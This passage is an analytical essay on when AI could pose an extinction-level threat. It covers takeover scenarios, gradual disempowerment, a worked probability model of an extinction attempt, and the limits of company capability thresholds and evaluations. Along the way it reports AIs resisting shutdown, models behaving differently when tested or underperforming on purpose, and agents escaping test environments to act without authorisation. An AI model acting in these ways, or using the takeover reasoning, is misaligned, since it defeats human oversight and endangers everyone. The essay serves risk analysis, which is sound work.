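Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. They could pay, persuade or threaten people on Earth to help them, or operate machines remotely. He expects a large population of AIs would also find a way to stop people switching them off. That is more plausible if AI already runs much of the economy than if all the copies are in a few closely watched data centres.

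His argument assumes that the AIs cooperate against humanity. If they do, spreading AI across many companies and governments offers no protection, because those systems would be on the attackers' side too. The attackers would lose much of their advantage in numbers if many AIs defended people instead. Copies of a single model seem more likely to share a goal than models from rival companies, so the danger depends partly on how many copies of one model are running.

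Keeping the number of AI copies low may not be enough. Once human-level AI exists, anyone who obtains enough computing power, including an AI that has escaped, can make many more copies. The supply of poorly guarded chips therefore matters too. But by "defeat" Karnofsky means that AI could kill, enslave or contain everyone, so AIs could defeat humanity and still leave people alive.

### Losing power without an attack

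*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI attacking them. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, that need disappears. States funded by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens than states that depend on taxes.

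Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions more quickly, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. Solving the problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. For example, if governments tax AI companies and give everyone an income, people avoid poverty but come to rely on governments that no longer need them.

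In the milder version, people grow richer while losing influence over the economy and the state. In the more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining supply chains that people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think the severe version could plausibly lead to extinction. It would require no sudden advance in AI, and it could happen even if each system did just what its owner asked.

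In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch made one of the few forecasts that date extinction itself. He gave a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on the handover happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If he is right, the point of no return could come about a decade before extinction.

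People might not notice that they were losing control to AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of RAND have modelled how groups make decisions as AI takes on a larger role. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that AI could replace the people who decide, join them, or choose which options they see. The third would be practically invisible, because people would not know what the AI had left out. He suggests watching trends such as how often people overrule an AI's recommendation.

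Gradual scenarios have their own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as airline passengers can choose their destination without flying the plane.

The step from losing influence to dying out is also less convincing than the steps before it. Some oil states give their citizens little say and still keep them fed, housed and even wealthy. But these states have human rulers and soldiers, and a fully automated state might have neither. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about losing control, but a weaker reason to expect extinction.

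### The same model in two worlds

All these accounts imply that the extinction-level threshold depends on how capable the AI is, what goals it or its users have, which machines and institutions it can reach, how many copies are running, and how strong the defences are. Those goals affect whether anyone tries to cause extinction and how many copies take part.

The danger an AI model poses depends heavily on its surroundings. Suppose the same model exists in two worlds, and in both of them the model or one of its users tries to kill everyone. No attempt is certain to work, so this example counts the model as an extinction-level threat if an attempt has at least a 1% chance of success.

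In the guarded world, robots are rare, so the plan needs human cooperation at 20 points, each with a 20% chance that somebody notices and stops it. In the automated world, AI already runs most laboratories, factories and power stations, so the plan needs people at only five points, each with a 5% chance that somebody stops it.

| | Guarded world | Automated world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody stops the plan | 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% | 0.95⁵ = 77% |
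| Chance that the AI can then survive without people and reach the last survivors | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the attempt causes extinction | 0.012% | 39% |

The model is far below the line in the guarded world and far above it in the automated one, although its abilities are identical.

No single change in the table pushes the guarded world past the threshold. The chance of extinction is 0.33% with only five points of human contact, 0.36% with weaker monitoring, and 0.58% with an AI that has a 50% chance of surviving and completing the extinction. But combining that last change with either of the others raises the chance to more than 15%. In this example, automating the infrastructure that keeps AI running is especially dangerous.

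The chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. If a hundred copies or users made independent attempts in the guarded world, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1.1%, just above the line. The real figure would probably be lower, because people would strengthen their defences after the first attempt they discovered.

A model could therefore cross the threshold years after its release without changing. If its weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. RAND warned in another paper that a software update may one day be enough to give a hostile AI control of millions of robots.

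Defences can also make it harder for an AI to cause extinction. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, all of which would help against human attackers too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency plans in case people fail to restrain an AI.

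The date of superintelligence may therefore be an inaccurate stand-in for the date of the threshold. The threshold could come later if superintelligent AI still had to wait for robots and factories, or earlier if many human-level AIs could already defeat a highly automated and badly defended world.

### Whether the threshold exists, and whether it is near

RAND started from the hypothesis, shared by some sceptics, that nothing could kill every last person. Its study supports this for nuclear war, but RAND could not rule out extinction from pathogens and judged that extreme heating could cause it. The team also thought that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four of the required abilities, perhaps by accident.

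Others doubt that superior intelligence brings that much power. A common argument is that people control the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, but Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. So a lead in intelligence is not always enough. But chimpanzees can't design weapons, run companies or copy themselves, and advanced AI might do all three. People are a closer comparison, though we took a long time to build the tools and organisations that give us our power.

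A capable AI might also never seek power. The usual argument that it would, summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is that taking power from people would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals. Critics reply that an AI with modest goals would have little use for so much power, and that companies may prefer specialised tools to a single general agent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines what seem to be the strongest objections to the argument and concludes that people should still take it seriously. Even an AI that never seeks power could be above the threshold, because someone might use it to attack.

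The view that AI has not yet reached the threshold is better supported. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But that finding dates from early 2026, and the length of software task that AI can complete has since been growing about tenfold a year. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cited evidence that progress had slowed, but later measurements have contradicted it. It also argued that other harms from AI are more urgent, but that doesn't make the threshold any further away.

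Yann LeCun calls every estimate of the probability of AI doom a wild guess, and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the probability at 10–20%, agrees that such numbers are guesses. Nobody can calculate the probability, but the lack of a reliable number isn't evidence that the danger is small.

The best reason to expect some delay is that AI still depends on people for almost everything physical. Human workers build the chip factories, repair the power lines and mine the metals, and replacing them would take an enormous number of robots. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2027, it might need years before it could survive without us. It could shorten that time by designing better robots and persuading people to build them, which many would probably be glad to do because the robots would be very profitable.

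## Why tests cannot mark the threshold in advance

If AI will depend on human workers for years after it outthinks them, people might hope to see the danger coming. AI companies try to make this more likely by defining capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards, and testing each new model for them. They set these thresholds far below the point at which AI could kill everyone, so that there is time to act. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and outside experts could not agree whether the company had already crossed one.

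### How the companies define their thresholds

The three best-known developers each have a threshold for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research:

- Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company crosses the line when AI helps to double the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, one way for AI to reach the Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.
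- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, has a level for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

A company whose models improve twice as fast as before would cross Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup. Neither number comes from a theory of when AI becomes dangerous. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) acknowledges the same problem in her definition of fully automated AI research. She counts research as automated if a company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". She writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

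The thresholds for biological weapons are also far below extinction. OpenAI's High level covers AI that gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, thousands of deaths or grave injuries count as severe harm. An attack that killed 10,000 people would qualify but leave more than 99.999% of humanity alive. AI may also take a long time to get from one level to the next. *AI and Biological Risk* forecast that AI could help novices with known weapons in late 2025, but with new ones only in early 2028.

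A model could therefore cross every one of these lines and still lack the robots, helpers and access it would need to attack all of humanity. A model could also become capable of such an attack without crossing any of them, because companies test only for dangers they have thought of and chosen to include. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk.

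Crossing a threshold also has milder consequences than it once did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's older policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to promise this alone while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz now expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

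### A rule about two, and estimates near two

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. One objection was that AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced all the researchers.

The current policy covers both possibilities. Anthropic crosses the threshold if a model could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if progress doubles, under conditions that Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out:

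- Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. The company judged that it had not crossed the threshold, because its indicators suggested a less than twofold speedup.

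METR had read the private version, whose figures implied a speedup of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

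The next day, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line already. She had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted report.

According to Zinner, Anthropic then changed its position and told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

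These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different times. METR's review covered July, Cotra considered progress up to October, and Anthropic's statement to investors was partly a forecast. The policy is right to allow forecasts, since a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders cannot check this forecast, because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or reveal how much acceleration it expected or when.

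Even for a single date, a small difference in the estimate can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed. METR's main estimate for October was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval reflects ordinary random error, there is roughly a 37% chance that the true figure is above two. With a central estimate of 2.1 and the same relative error, the chance would be about 62%. A strict cutoff at two would give opposite results for these estimates, even though the evidence would have changed very little.

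The interval is also too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, by changing its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The earlier period that METR used for comparison may have included a slow period for Anthropic. The figure of 1.9 would fall to 1.7 if the company's normal pace was 10% faster than METR measured, and rise to 2.0 if it was 5% slower. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest pace the company has sustained without much help from AI, which could well be higher than an average over 19 months.

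AI that speeds up progress 2.1-fold is hardly more dangerous than AI that speeds it up 1.9-fold. A company still needs some rule for when to act, but it shouldn't find a 1.97-fold speedup reassuring just because it falls below a threshold of 2.

Delay is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the exact number. METR's review appeared 113 days after the period it covered, and the length of software task that AI can complete now doubles about every 110 days. Anthropic has told investors that much of its evidence is "derived from lagging indicators", and that it has previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

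### Why test results mislead

A test gives reassurance only while models fail it. If a model can't do a simple version of a dangerous task, it presumably can't do the full version. Once a model passes, its developer needs a harder test or a different argument. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to score above 16 hours on METR's time-horizon scale, a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The tests could still show that a later model was much more capable, but not how much more.

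A model can also fail a test that it would have passed with better instructions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that the same version of GPT-3 answered correctly rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Better tools, more time and more attempts can have similar effects. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. A failed test therefore shows only that the model could not do the task with that set-up and budget.

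Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better then than at other times. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz argues that the problem is worst when a model is dangerous, because such a model would gain most from passing. Evaluators can look for signs of this behaviour in a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), reading that reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating.

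Outsiders can't test models that a company keeps internal. The August report disclosed an internal "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios. By Mowshowitz's account, it was only about a month of progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities. But on a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. That looks like a large step, and this test is more relevant to the threshold than the general index. Even METR, which had unusual access, did not run the unreleased models itself.

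Tests can exaggerate danger too. AI models do well on written biology tests, but that does not show they can help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

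The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, so a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the number who finished from five to ten. The participants also did not intend to hurt anyone. A determined group might practise for longer, and it would now have much better models.

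### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Companies could prepare more easily if dangerous abilities developed gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, but scores rose sharply in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10²² operations.

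Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in larger models' test scores came mostly from how the tests were scored. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the jumps they examined appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they counted the digits GPT-3 got wrong, instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

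Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and each new model is five percentage points more reliable per step than the last.

| Model | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Likely passes in a test of 30 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 0.2% | 0 |
| B | 79% | 0.9% | 0 |
| C | 84% | 3.1% | 1 |
| D | 89% | 9.7% | 3 |
| E | 94% | 29% | 9 |
| F | 99% | 82% | 25 |

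Scoring the individual steps would show the same gain from each model to the next. On a pass-or-fail test, however, models A and B look equally useless, and F seems to improve suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue convincingly that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look sudden on a graph, as Wei and colleagues had themselves noted. But this is limited comfort, because harm can be all-or-nothing too. A plan to release a pathogen may hurt nobody if it fails at the last step, and the next model may complete it. Scores for partial progress give warning only if testers know the steps, and they won't know the steps of a method that nobody has thought of.

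Broad trends have still been fairly regular. The time horizons METR measures have grown for years without a sudden leap of several orders of magnitude. But we can predict roughly how capable next year's models will be more easily than we can predict their specific abilities, and a threshold for one dangerous ability depends on predicting that specific ability.

### Whether an alarm will sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should not wait for a sign everyone accepts that such AI is near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time, because each person saw the others staying calm. Smoke is evidence of a fire, but when an alarm sounds, everyone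 also knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky did not expect a clear signal that AGI was near. He thought experts would keep disagreeing about how close it was until almost the end, since even inventors can misjudge their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for another fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. They struggled to answer, and he concluded that people who can't say what AI will still be unable to do in two years have no basis for ruling out AGI for decades.

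METR's November report is the closest thing to an alarm so far. Several forecasters shortened their timelines within two weeks. Häggström (2026) called for the "emergency brakes" in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, and Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano called for a pause. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had already asked in September for the industry to slow down, and then proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

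Much of the evidence had been public for months, but people acted when a respected outsider confirmed it and they could see others acting. This fits Yudkowsky's account of what an alarm does.

In other ways, the autumn's events support his prediction. Many sceptics were unmoved, and people interpreted the same events very differently. Over the preceding months, AI agents had escaped from their test environments in three major incidents and taken unauthorised actions online. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) agreed that parts of this were worrying but objected to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. When Anthropic decided that it had met its own threshold, Zinner could find the news only in a revised share prospectus.

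Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute because any remaining disagreement counts in its favour. It also can't show that the sceptics are wrong. If superintelligence turns out to be 30 years away, the people who did not act in 2026 were not ignoring an imminent danger. His argument is a reason not to treat the lack of agreement as evidence of safety.

### Acting without a precise line

Since nobody can locate the danger exactly, companies can leave a margin and act early. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one. Google DeepMind sets alert scores below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a critical level, even if it improves between rounds of tests. In assessing GPT-5, METR also considered whether near-future models might be dangerous.

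A margin runs out sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a fourfold margin lasts about five months. At twice that pace it lasts about two and a half months, roughly as long as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. To keep the same warning time, a company would have to widen its margins as its research accelerated.

Another approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The company has to show why a model is safe instead of waiting for a test to show that it isn't. OpenAI (2026) adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. The report's argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered enough ways for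 things to go wrong.

A safety case is only as good as its weakest important claim. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had strong hidden abilities, many of its other claims would also fail. Mowshowitz also questions how reassuring the report's analysis of eight routes to disaster is. Anthropic designed its defences with those routes in mind, so they are a poor sample of the surprises it might face.

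Simple oversights can also undermine the argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards. Mowshowitz mentions an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed past tests after similar events at OpenAI.

Outside assessors can catch some of these mistakes if companies let them see enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. Under terms announced in October, six METR staff have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced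 agreements with four outside groups, which publish independently but may have to accept redactions and delays.

Close access helps with unreleased models and shortens the delay before an outsider notices a change. But it does not let the public check the result, as the redactions in METR's November report showed. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let elected officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.
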